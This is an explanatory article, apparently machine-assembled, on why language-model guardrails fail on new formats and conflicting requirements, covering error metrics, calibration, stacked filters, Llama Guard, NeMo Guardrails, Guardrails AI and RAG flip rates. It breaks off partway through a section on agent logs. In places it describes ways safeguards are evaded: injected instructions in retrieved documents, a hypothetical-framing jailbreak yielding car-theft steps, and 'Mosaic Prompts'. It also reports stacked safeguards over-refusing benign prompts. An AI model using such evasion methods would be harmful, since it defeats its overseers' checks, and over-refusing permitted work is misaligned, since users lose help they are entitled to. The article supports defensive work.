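# Why guardrails for language models fail on new tasks and multiple requirements, and what has been tried instead

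## What guardrails do and how they are judged

A guardrail is a program that checks the input or output of a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and then passes, changes, blocks or flags it. The model it protects is called the base model. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail more formally as an algorithm that takes in the base model's input, output or both and determines "if and how some enforcement actions can be taken" to reduce the risk in them. Many guardrails are safety classifiers, which are models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, often with a category of harm. Others match text against a list of patterns, and some are general-purpose language models instructed to act as judges.

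An operator usually has several requirements for the whole system, and a guardrail is one way of trying to meet them. The system should not produce or help with harmful content or actions (safety). It should treat people and groups alike unless they differ in a relevant way (fairness). It should not reveal personal information to anyone who should not have it (privacy), and it should still be useful.

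### Where a guardrail sits and what it can do

A guardrail in front of the base model checks the user's request before the model answers. Blocking a request at this stage saves the computation needed to generate an answer, but the guardrail checks only the request, so it misses material that arrives later, such as a web page the model looks up. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this gap with a worked example, using assumed rates, in which malicious instructions hidden in retrieved documents succeed 80% of the time against the base model alone, 76% with an input classifier, and 42% with an output filter as well. A guardrail behind the base model checks the finished answer, so it can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent.

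An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending e-mail. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) points out that an agent's safety depends on its sequence of actions as well as the text of its replies. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a short command that deletes everything on a computer. The danger is that nobody can undo the command, but a classifier built for chat judges it by the words around it. A guardrail for an agent therefore checks each action before it runs. In *OSGuard* (2026), the guardrail receives the user's original instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action, and labels the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. If the action is unrelated or unsafe, the guardrail blocks it and gives the agent a short explanation. The agent then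 proposes another action, and this repeats until one is allowed or the agent runs out of attempts.

Besides blocking a bad item outright, a guardrail can have it rewritten or escalate it, which means asking a person. *RAIL Guard* (2026) describes a system that scores a draft on eight dimensions and, if the score is too low, sends the draft to another model to rewrite, along with the reasons for the score. For agents, *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) uses corrective feedback, such as a note that a required parameter is missing. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) makes asking a separate verdict alongside executing and refusing, because a system with only two verdicts has to leave every unclear case to the user.

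Guardrails don't change the base model. Developers can also train the model to behave well by rewarding good answers and penalising harmful ones. This training affects every answer without an extra program, but it requires access to the model's internals and must be repeated when the rules change. An operator can put a guardrail around a model it does not own and replace the guardrail when the rules change. The two approaches work together, and *AgentTrust* presents the external check as a way to catch mistakes that a trained model still makes. Their errors also add up, because a legitimate request gets no useful answer if either the guardrail blocks it or the base model refuses it.

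### Counting the errors

Suppose a guardrail checks 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The counts below are invented.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Passed | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 45 harmless requests that the guardrail flagged are false positives, and the 20 harmful requests that it passed are false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flagged, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Recall is the share of harmful requests that it flagged, 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, 80 out of 125, or 64%. Accuracy is the share of all requests that it classified correctly, 935 out of 1,000, or 93.5%, but a guardrail that flagged nothing would still score 90% because 900 of the requests are harmless.

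Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, F1, which is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is 0.71, which is twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the false positives and the false negatives (160/225). This formula leaves out the 855 harmless requests that the guardrail correctly passed, so their number does not affect the score.

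A guardrail that flags everything has a recall of 1, because it misses nothing, and a precision of p, the share of harmful items in the test set. Its F1 is therefore 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.67 if half the items are harmful, 0.95 if nine in ten are, and 0.18 with the 10% in the table. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that a classifier with no information can't get a higher expected F1 than this. If it flags items at random, its expected F1 rises with every further item it flags, so it maximises the score by flagging them all.

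This affects published scores. In the R-Judge benchmark, models judge whether logs of agents' behaviour are unsafe, and 52.7% of the logs are. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that answering "unsafe" every time gives an F1 of 0.690, which is higher than five of the 21 models they tested. All five could still tell safe logs from unsafe ones to some degree. An F1 of 0.70 is therefore little better than always answering "unsafe" on a balanced test set, but it is a considerable achievement when few items are harmful.

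Precision also depends on the share of cases that are harmful, which is often far lower in real traffic than in test sets. If the guardrail in the table keeps its recall and false positive rate but only 1% of requests are harmful, its precision falls from 64% to about 14% and its F1 from 0.71 to 0.24. *StepShield* (2026) describes a language model that judges agents' actions, with a measured recall of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%. When 8.1% of the cases are harmful, only about 60% of its alerts are correct.

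Most safety classifiers produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which the guardrail flags an item. An F1 score describes performance at only one threshold, which may flag more safe requests than the operator can accept. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared their classifier with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model that read the same safety policy in its prompt. Their F1 scores on harmful requests were 88.8% and 88.5%. When each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, the classifier caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. The developers built the benchmark around the policy they trained the classifier on, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. But the reason they give is general: models that reason before giving a verdict tend to produce scores very close to 0 or 1, and a threshold cannot separate cases with the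 same score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found the same with guardrails that also handle images, where a reasoning guardrail kept only about a tenth of its recall at a false positive limit of 1%.

Guardrails are judged separately on calibration. A guardrail is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups decisions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. In the table, the guardrail got 935 of 1,000 decisions right. Suppose it was 99% confident in 800 of them and got 776 right (97%), and 90% confident in the other 200 and got 159 right (79.5%). The gaps are 2 and 10.5 points, and the weighted average is 3.7 points.

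Real guardrails have often done much worse. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine and found them overconfident. Even the best had an average error of 14.4 points on users' requests and 11.4 on model responses. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a more recent guardrail with an average error of 8.75 points, but also finds that some of the most accurate classifiers have less reliable confidence. This matters wherever an operator uses confidence to decide which cases to block automatically and which to send to a person, because the person never sees the overconfident errors.

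Miss rates are harder to calculate when a guardrail can escalate an action to human review, which neither allows nor blocks it. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested several checks on 560 agent actions that should have been stopped. One of the checks, a language model, escalated 47 of them. Its miss rate was 1.4% if escalated actions count as caught and 9.8% if they count as missed. The right figure depends on whether someone is available to review them.

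### Why safety, fairness and privacy need different evidence

All of these measures assume that each item has a correct label. For safety that is often reasonable, because the text alone is often enough to judge by. Someone who reads a request for instructions to build a bomb, for example, can usually tell that it is harmful. But an agent can do damage through a series of steps that each look harmless, so judging each step separately is not always enough.

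Checking responses one at a time cannot establish whether a guardrail is fair. Suppose it wrongly blocks 3% of legitimate requests written in one dialect and 9% of those written in another. Each wrongly blocked request looks like an ordinary mistake, and the unfairness appears only when someone compares the error rates for the two groups. For this reason, Dong and colleagues expect a settled definition of fairness to be "distribution-based, rather than point-based". A safety classifier can catch a slur in a single answer, but a system that never produces slurs can still wrongly block one group's requests three times as often as another's.

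Computer scientists call requirements like this hyperproperties, which are properties that relate several runs of a system to one another. They are hard to check because, as *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) explains, a violation generally involves a set of runs rather than a single one. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) adds that for some hyperproperties, no finite amount of observation can justify a verdict. Fairness between groups is easier to check, since an operator with enough decisions can estimate the error rates. But this requires keeping records across decisions, which a filter does not do if it discards each text after judging it.

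Guardrails fail on privacy for another reason, which is that the text leaves out the facts that decide the case. The leading theory of privacy is contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) summarises it as the view that privacy is the appropriateness of a flow of information, which depends on who shares what, with whom, for what purpose and on what terms. For example, a student's bank account number is fine in a message to the university employee arranging the student's stipend, but sending it to a stranger is a leak. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) put four language models in charge of such details in simulated conversations. All four gave the information to rightful recipients in every case observed, but they also gave it to the wrong people.

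A filter that receives only the text must give the two messages about the bank account the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. More training on the same input cannot fix this, because the input doesn't show who is asking, whose data it is or what that person agreed to. Even with that information, the verdict may be disputed, because people often disagree about what counts as a violation, as *Say Something Else* (2026) notes. A filter that checks one text at a time can therefore help make a system safer, but it cannot establish that the system is safe, fair and private.

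### What happens when filters are stacked

Adding a separate filter for each problem can increase the share of legitimate requests that are wrongly blocked. Suppose an operator installs five filters, each of which wrongly blocks 3% of legitimate requests, and a request must pass all five. If the filters' errors are independent, a legitimate request gets through with probability 0.97⁵, or about 0.86, so the five together wrongly block about 14% of legitimate requests. With ten such filters, the figure is about 26%.

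Assuming independence is pessimistic here, because correlated errors produce fewer false positives than the simple calculation suggests. The stack would block only 3% of legitimate requests if all five filters made their mistakes on the same ones, and 15% if their mistakes never overlapped.

Misses work the opposite way, because a harmful item gets through only when every filter that could catch it fails. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) shows both effects with two errors that each occur 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, at least one occurs 9.75% of the time and both occur 0.25% of the time. With the correlation measured in the paper, about 0.3, the chance of at least one error falls slightly to 8.33%, while the chance of both rises to 1.67%, almost seven times as high.

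Yang found this pattern in practice. Two language models that each missed 10.5% of dangerous agent actions missed 5.2% together, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of fixed text-matching rules that missed 13.4% on its own missed only 1.3% when paired with one of those models, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. Combining different mechanisms seems to help more than adding copies of the same one, though the rules missed 52.9% of cases in cloud computing, an area they did not cover. Single-purpose filters mostly do not provide redundancy, because each targets a different harm. A hate speech filter, for example, is unlikely to catch a fraudulent request that the fraud filter missed. An operator who stacks such filters therefore gets the false positives of all of them but little extra protection against each harm.

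Combining safeguards can also cause more false refusals than testing them separately would suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, combined seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. When the safeguards were tested separately, 60% of benign prompts were refused by at least one of them. The combined stack refused 83%. Some of the safeguards alter the prompt, so the next one receives different text than it did when tested alone. The researchers had also set four of the seven to block just 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions, but this setting did not carry over to other collections of harmless text.

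### Two separate questions

That last failure is an instance of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a guardrail and the data it receives in use. The shift can be in the kind of harm, the policy (the written rules for an application) or the interface (the form in which a case arrives, such as a single prompt, a conversation or an agent's log). *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) found that every public guardrail it tested had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one unfamiliar interface.

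A guardrail that handles new tasks well may still fail to meet several requirements at once, and the reverse is also true. It could recognise harm in every format and still block one group's legitimate requests more often than another's. Or it could meet its targets for safety, fairness and privacy on a test set and miss all of them when its users start sending agent logs. More varied training data may help with unfamiliar cases, but it does not resolve conflicts between requirements, which are common. Dong and colleagues list fairness and privacy as one example. To compare error rates between groups, an operator has to know which group each user belongs to, and users would often rather not share that information.

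## Three early toolkits and the 2024 argument for systematic design

In a paper presented at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Dong and colleagues examined three open-source systems: Llama Guard from Meta, NeMo Guardrails from NVIDIA, and Guardrails AI from a company of the same name. They argued that all three let developers write rules but offer no method for deciding what the rules should be, or what happens when they clash.

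The three systems work in very different ways, and following one exchange through each shows how. In this example from the Llama Guard paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the base model tells them to go to the zoo and steal one.

### Llama Guard: a classifier that reads a list of categories

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built Llama Guard, a safety classifier, by fine-tuning Llama2-7b, a small general-purpose language model, on labelled conversations. Each prompt contains a numbered list of unsafe categories with descriptions, the conversation, an instruction to judge either the user or the base model, and the format of the verdict. The classifier outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the numbers of the violated categories.

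Llama Guard runs twice on the tiger exchange. It labels the user's question "safe", because asking how to buy a tiger violates none of the categories, and the reply "unsafe", with the code for criminal planning. The operator's own software then has to decide whether to block the reply. The software can also set a threshold on the probability that Llama Guard gave to the word "unsafe".

Because the categories are in the prompt, an operator can change them without retraining the model, but the researchers first had to train the model to use the list. In some training examples, they deleted the category that the conversation violated and changed the correct answer to "safe". A model that had only learned what harmful text looks like would get these examples wrong. The researchers also shuffled the category numbers so that the model couldn't memorise them.

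The training data was small, drawn from 13,997 pairs of prompts and responses that Meta's in-house red team (people who test a system by attacking it) labelled under six categories. Three quarters of the pairs went into training and the rest into testing. The categories were very uneven in size, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about suicide and self-harm.

Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with two existing moderation services using the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and has a maximum of 1.

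| Test set (users' prompts) | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation service | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard's own | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| OpenAI's | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard and OpenAI's service each scored highest on the test set that followed that tool's own rules. None of the three was trained for ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, and all three did much worse on it. Some of that drop may be because harmful messages are rare in real traffic.

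Changing the list of categories raised Llama Guard's score on OpenAI's test set slightly, from 0.837 with its original categories to 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding two to four examples for each category raised it to 0.872, higher than the score of OpenAI's own service. Llama Guard was an early version of the policy-conditioned guardrail, which reads an operator's full rules when it runs. The researchers also noted two limits. All the labelled data was in English, and a user might be able to manipulate the classifier with instructions hidden in the conversation.

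Later classifiers kept the basic design. Google's ShieldGemma (2024) comes in three sizes, so an operator can choose between speed and accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard (2025) adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, and one version checks a reply piece by piece as the base model generates it.

### NeMo Guardrails: scripted conversations

NeMo Guardrails (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) sits between the user and the base model and steers the conversation. Developers write its rules in Colang, a language that mixes English with Python-like code. They provide sample user messages, give each a short label for what the user wants, and write "flows" that specify what the system does next.

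Suppose a pet shop runs an assistant and has written a label called "ask about buying wild animals", with a few sample questions. Its flow tells the assistant to say that it cannot help. The tiger question then goes through these steps:

1. The toolkit converts the question into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and looks up the sample messages nearest to it (five, in the published example).
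2. It puts those samples and their labels into a prompt, and a language model writes a label for the new question.
3. If the label matches a flow, the flow determines the next step. Otherwise the language model chooses one.
4. The language model writes a reply that carries out that step.

The assistant declines, so the advice to rob a zoo never appears. But this works only if the developer foresaw the question. If no flow matches, the language model can still give the bad advice, and a separate output check has to catch it. That check prompts a language model with the question, "Is this output legal, ethical and not harmful to any person?"

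Dong and colleagues say the system's effectiveness is closely tied to the nearest-neighbour lookup in the first step. But the lookup only selects examples. The language model then writes the label, and it can write one that the developer never defined. Rebedea and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo produced a wide variety of labels, and they suggested accepting a label similar to a defined one. A mistake can therefore come from the lookup, the labelling or a missing flow, so a developer has to test all three.

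The toolkit's input and output checks worked well in a small test on equal numbers of harmful and helpful requests. GPT-3.5-turbo alone refused about 93% of the harmful requests. With both checks, the system blocked close to 99% of them, but it also blocked 2% of the helpful ones. The steps in the scripted conversations run one after another, and together they take about three times as long and cost about three times as much as an ordinary reply. Rebedea and colleagues advise against relying on the toolkit alone for safety, and they describe its sample applications as demonstrations, which developers should strengthen before use.

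NVIDIA has since expanded the toolkit. Its *Guardrails Configuration* lists five points where a check can run: on the user's input, on retrieved documents, on the course of the dialogue, before or after a tool runs, and on the output.

### Guardrails AI: specify the output, check it and try again

Guardrails AI began with a different problem. Software can't use a model's answer if it has the wrong form. *Use Guardrails via RAIL* explains the toolkit's specification language, a dialect of XML. A developer lists the fields an answer must contain, the type of each field, the checks it must pass and what to do if a check fails. One example extracts a bank's fees from a document. Each fee's name must be two words long, and if the model writes three, the toolkit asks it to try again.

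The toolkit calls the base model, extracts the structured part of its answer, corrects simple type errors (such as the text "1" where a number belongs) and runs the checks. If a check fails and the developer has allowed retries, the toolkit sends the model a description of the error and repeats the process until the answer passes or the retries run out.

Suppose the developer of the pet-shop assistant has set up only a check for offensive words. The reply "Go to the zoo, steal one" passes because it contains none. To block it, the developer would have to add a check for criminal advice. Guardrails AI's *The Guardrails Hub* lists 65 ready-made checks, including ones for biased text, banned words and mentions of competitors. PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists one based on ShieldGemma that screens users' prompts against a policy. The developer still has to work out which checks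 the application needs, without help from the toolkit.

The corrective action determines what the user sees. In an example from Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions*, the base model replies "damn you!" and fails a word-list check. With "reask", the model gets an explanation of the error and another attempt. With "fix", the toolkit deletes the offending word and returns "you!". With "filter" or "refrain", the user gets an empty response. With "noop", the toolkit records the failure and returns the reply unchanged. "Exception" raises an error for the application to handle.

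By default, if a developer specifies a check that the toolkit doesn't support, the toolkit raises no error and applies no quality check to that field. A developer can turn on a strict mode that reports such mistakes, but anyone who leaves it off could wrongly believe that a requirement is being enforced.

### The argument against building guardrails rule by rule

Dong and colleagues say that the three systems provide only "basic infrastructure", meaning a language for rules and some example workflows. They mainly object that each rule applies independently of the others. They doubt that such a design can handle conflicts between rules, which they consider typical. They list conflicts between fairness and privacy, and between robustness (working reliably on unusual or hostile input) and each of privacy, fairness and explainability.

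Guardrails AI's current documentation partly answers this objection. The toolkit can run several checks on one field at the same time, and when failures call for different actions, it follows a fixed order of priority: exception, which stops everything, then filter and refrain, then reask, and finally fix. So if a reply contains both an insult and a phone number, and the developer chose "reask" for insults and "fix" for phone numbers, the toolkit asks for a new reply instead of deleting the number.

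But this order ranks repairs, not requirements, so a check for two-word names takes priority over a privacy check if the first is set to "reask" and the second to "fix". It also can't resolve a conflict between two checks that no reply could satisfy together. Suppose a bank requires every reply to quote the customer's account number but also forbids account numbers in replies. If both checks are set to "reask", the toolkit merges the two error messages into one, and the model retries until it reaches the limit. For complicated applications, Guardrails AI recommends raising exceptions and writing code to handle them. That leaves the decision to developers, who Dong and colleagues say lack a method for making it.

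NeMo Guardrails has a similar gap. Developers can run its checks one after another or in parallel, but NVIDIA warns that parallel checks that alter the user's input can produce wrong results, because the outcome may depend on which check finishes first. For example, if one check removes personal details while another judges the same message, the timing could affect the verdict.

Dong and colleagues also object to the common practice of blocking text above some toxicity score, which they say lacks "valid justification and assurance". NVIDIA's example of how to run Guardrails AI's checks inside NeMo Guardrails sets the toxicity threshold at 0.5, but an operator can't tell from that number how many customers it will wrongly block. Even when researchers tune a threshold, they often tune it to a test set. Inan and colleagues, for instance, gave Microsoft's moderation service whichever threshold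 had the highest average precision on each dataset. This favoured a competitor, but an operator can't do the same with unlabelled traffic.

Finally, Dong and colleagues argue that requirements differ between applications and are hard to define. Their example is crime prevention, where words like "guns" and "crime" are part of ordinary work and a general-purpose filter could interfere with that work. They add that privacy can matter less inside a company than in public, and that regulations differ between countries.

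When someone expresses an intention to harm themselves, Llama Guard's guidelines treat any response without links to health resources as inappropriate, "even if entirely supportive". This is a cautious rule for a general chatbot, but a counselling service whose staff are already in touch with the person might reasonably want a different one. More training data would not settle which rule is right, because the classifier would only learn to apply its developers' chosen rule more accurately.

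In a companion survey, *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024) marked which of eight properties each of six tools could address. All six had ticks for hallucination (made-up facts) and toxicity, but none had a tick for robustness, and none had ticks for both fairness and privacy. The list is now out of date, since Guardrails AI offers checks for both biased text and personal information. But finding biased text in one reply is different from treating groups equally over thousands of decisions, so a tick for fairness is weak evidence that a tool doesn't block legitimate requests from some groups more than others.

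### Four proposals

The paper's first proposal is to resolve conflicts between requirements explicitly. It draws on requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering in which developers work out what a system must do before building it. Dong and colleagues cite a 1998 paper by van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier and recommend combining logic, which can reveal incompatible requirements, with decision theory, which can help choose between them. In the bank example, a developer would discover before launch that no reply can satisfy both rules. The bank might then decide to let replies show the last four digits to logged-in customers.

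They also want a multidisciplinary team to write and justify the requirements for each application. They base this on socio-technical theory, which treats an organisation's people and its technology as parts of one system. An engineer can measure how often a guardrail blocks questions about medication, but a pharmacist is better able to judge which of those questions it should have allowed.

The third proposal is a neural-symbolic design, which combines models that learn from data with explicit rules or logic. Learned models would handle common cases, where data is plentiful, and symbolic components would handle rare ones in a way people can inspect. Dong and colleagues classify existing systems by how closely the two parts are connected. They place Llama Guard and NeMo Guardrails in the simplest type, in which a neural network takes in symbols such as words and outputs symbols. Guardrails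 AI belongs to the next type, a conventional program that calls learned classifiers. (NeMo Guardrails arguably belongs there too, since a conventional program interprets its flows and calls a language model as needed.) Dong and colleagues suggest that guardrails might need a much tighter connection, with symbolic reasoning inside the network. Their example is Pointer Networks, a 2015 design that was not made for moderation, so the idea needed more research before developers could adopt it.

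Finally, they recommend a development life cycle modelled on two standards for safety-critical software, ISO 26262 for road vehicles and DO-178B/C for aircraft. The process runs from specification through design and testing to release and maintenance. In the V-model, the version they favour, each stage of development has a matching stage of testing. At the end, the developers write a safety argument, which is a structured case, based on the evidence, that the system is safe enough.

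Testing would have two parts. For a single requirement, the developers would use statistical certification to show, with a stated level of confidence, that the guardrail meets a target. Suppose a guardrail catches every one of 299 harmful requests drawn at random. If its true miss rate were 1% or higher, the chance of this result would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. The developers could then say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of such requests. This guarantee holds only while users send requests like those in the test.

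For several requirements at once, the 2024 paper proposes finding the Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved on one requirement without getting worse on another. Suppose setting A misses 5% of harmful requests and blocks 10% of legitimate ones, B misses 10% and blocks 4%, and C misses 12% and blocks 11%. C is worse than A and B on both counts, so the developers can discard it. A and B are both on the Pareto front, so the multidisciplinary team has to choose between them by judging how bad each kind of error is.

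### How well the argument holds up

Dong and colleagues criticize existing toolkits more convincingly than they support their alternative. They report no experiment comparing a guardrail built by their process with one built in the ordinary way. They say they replicated all three toolkits, but they publish no measurements from the replications, and their demonstrations use ChatGPT instead. In one, ChatGPT gives step-by-step instructions for stealing a car after the user presents the request as hypothetical. This shows that a widely used system could fail, but not that a different development process would have prevented the failure.

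Their comparison of the toolkits also contains errors. It marks NeMo Guardrails as having no output check and working only with ChatGPT, but Rebedea and colleagues had already described an output check in 2023 and tested the toolkit with open models such as Falcon and Llama 2. These errors don't affect the point about conflicting rules, but they make the toolkits seem more limited than they were.

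The paper's main example of a conflict, between safety and intelligence, is also weakly supported. Dong and colleagues suggest that guardrails can make a model too cautious, and cite research that found ChatGPT's answers to sensitive questions shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140 between March and June 2023. But they also cite a reply by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who attributed the changes largely to further training and to the way the researchers evaluated the model. Further training changes the base model, so the shorter answers are little evidence of the effect of an external guardrail.

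The analogy to cars and aircraft has a more basic problem. Engineers can usually specify what a brake must do and expect the specification to remain valid for years, but chatbot users change what they ask, and some search for gaps. The companion survey describes an attack called Mosaic Prompts, in which a user obtains several permissible answers in separate conversations and assembles them into something the guardrail would have blocked, so the system can fail even when every verdict is correct. A careful life cycle could help developers notice this risk, but they can't remove it by testing a filter that judges each answer separately.

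Dong and colleagues partly accept this, conceding that some conflicts "may not be entirely resolvable", especially in a general framework meant for many applications. They recommend designing guardrails for specific, well-defined situations. This is sensible advice for a bank or a hospital, but it means repeating much of the work for each application, and there is little reason to expect a guardrail designed for one narrow situation to perform well when the situation changes. The proposal therefore addresses multiple requirements better than it addresses new tasks.

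Others have since worked on parts of the programme. In *AI Ethics by Design*, Šekrst, McHugh and Cefalu (2024) propose a framework in which users write their own rules, group them into policies and choose how to settle conflicts. The system could take a weighted average of the guardrails' positions or rank them so that the more important one always takes precedence. Averaging gives the system no guidance when two guardrails are complete opposites, because they cancel out. Ranking avoids that problem, but a weak preference with a high rank can override a strong one with a low rank. Šekrst and colleagues favour averaging by default and ranking when the guardrails cancel out. They also suggest resolving conflicts according to context or asking a person.

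This is more specific than anything in the three toolkits, and a public prototype demonstrates the rules. Šekrst and colleagues represent guardrails as vectors and use the angle between two vectors to measure how strongly the guardrails oppose each other. But they don't show how to turn a rule such as "avoid conversation about religion" into a vector that behaves this way. They report no data, and all three authors work for Preamble, the company whose product the paper describes.

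They also disagree with Dong and colleagues about how common conflicts are. They think the values of a single user or organisation will rarely contradict each other in practice. That may be true of the values themselves, but acting on them can still create conflicts, since a company that values both fairness and privacy needs personal data to check that it is being fair.

The neural-symbolic proposal has made more progress. Researchers have built guardrails that connect several detectors through logical rules, and Amazon sells a version of the idea. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* describes a service that validates a model's responses against a formal policy and returns findings, which the application can use to rewrite an invalid answer or ask the user a question. These systems implement one of the 2024 paper's four proposals, but they don't test its larger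 claim that the whole process produces better guardrails. To test that claim, researchers would have to build guardrails for the same application with and without the process and measure both against every requirement.

### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act requires a process close to the one Dong and colleagues propose, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An ordinary customer-service chatbot would usually not be in this class. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the system's life and to test it against metrics and thresholds they set in advance. They must also consider how the Act's requirements interact when applied together.

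This is a legal duty to consider several requirements together, but it does not prescribe a joint test. The Act sets no limit on how much error rates may differ between groups, and no standard for trading off missed harm against wrongly blocked requests. It addresses bias mainly through rules on data, and the General Data Protection Regulation covers most privacy questions. The main duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name. A deployer, which only uses the system, has lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions and monitoring how the system performs.

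None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It lists safety, privacy and fairness among the characteristics of trustworthy AI and says that dealing with each one separately will not make a system trustworthy. It notes, for example, that when data is scarce, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy, which can affect fairness. But the framework is voluntary and leaves each organisation to decide which trade-offs to accept.

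## The same request in a different format

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds documents related to the user's request and adds them to the prompt for the base model to use in its answer. Harmless documents don't make a harmful request safer, so a guardrail should reach the same verdict with or without them. In practice, adding them changes a sizeable share of verdicts. A larger change of format, such as from a chat to an agent's log, can make a guardrail miss almost all harmful content.

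### Adding harmless documents

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrails on 6,795 harmful queries from seven public benchmarks. The researchers ran each guardrail on every query twice, once on the query alone and once with five retrieved documents attached. These documents were the best matches for the query among almost 28 million short pieces of English Wikipedia. Three of the guardrails were versions of Llama Guard (2, 3 and 4). The other two were gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, general-purpose OpenAI models that the researchers turned into guardrails by giving them Llama Guard's instructions.

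The guardrails were also tested on responses. Eight language models produced 54,179 responses to the queries with the documents attached. Each guardrail judged the same response twice, once with the query alone and once with the query and its documents.

The main measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the two verdicts differ:

flip rate = cases with different verdicts / all cases

This calculation doesn't require correct labels, so an operator could run it on its own traffic. But it measures only consistency, so a guardrail that passed everything would have a perfect flip rate of zero. The researchers therefore also counted the flips that turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

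On average, the guardrails flipped 10.9% of their verdicts on queries when documents were attached. In 72% of those flips, the guardrail caught a harmful query when it appeared alone but missed it with the documents. On responses, the guardrails flipped 8.4% of their verdicts. The responses had no labels, so the researchers checked 150 of these flips by hand and found that 64% were for the worse. Random variation probably explains little of this, because the researchers set the guardrails to always give their most likely answer.

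Flip rates varied widely between guardrails, from 3% to 24% on queries. Llama Guard 4, the newest of the three Llama Guards, had the highest rate. It missed an extra 21.6% of the harmful queries and caught an extra 2.4%, which raised its miss rate by about 19 points. On responses, it was the steadiest of the Llama Guards. gpt-oss-20b was the second steadiest guardrail on queries but the least steady on responses, with a flip rate of about 15%. An operator can't assume that a guardrail that is steady on one will be steady on the other.

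A single document caused most of the effect. gpt-oss-20b flipped 12.4% of its verdicts on responses with one document attached and 15.5% with eight. Documents from a different retrieval method also caused flips, as did random Wikipedia documents unrelated to the query, though the random ones usually caused somewhat fewer. The length and topic of the added text therefore explain only a small part of the problem. Llama Guard 4 is a partial exception, because the share of its flips that were for the worse rose from 55% with one document to 95% with ten.

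She et al. repeated the test with 1,569 harmless queries from two benchmarks of over-refusal. The guardrails flipped about 14% of these verdicts, and 67% of the flips corrected an "unsafe" verdict to "safe". On the harmful queries, 72% of the flips also went from "unsafe" to "safe", but there the change introduced an error. The researchers suggest that guardrails associate encyclopaedic text with safe content, or that they default to "safe" when the input becomes complicated. An operator could offset a general drift towards "safe" by flagging at a lower score, but that would not correct the roughly three in ten flips that went the other way.

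Two remedies helped only a little. Giving gpt-oss-120b more time to reason lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 points on responses. The smaller gpt-oss model ran out of space while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases. Rewriting the instructions to tell the guardrails to ignore any retrieved documents lowered the flip rate on responses for all five guardrails and on queries for three. However, for four of the five, it also raised the share of query flips that were for the worse.

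An operator could avoid the problem by showing the guardrail only the user's query, but then it would miss malicious instructions hidden in a retrieved document. Checking the query and the documents separately would deal with both problems, but the second check would add its own false positives. The study covers only five guardrails and one collection of documents, so flip rates elsewhere could be quite different.

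### From chats to agents' logs

An agent's log differs from a chat much more than a query with documents differs from one without. The log contains the user's instructions, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' results, and the harm may be in any of these. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 such logs, of which 497 are unsafe. They average nine turns and almost 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

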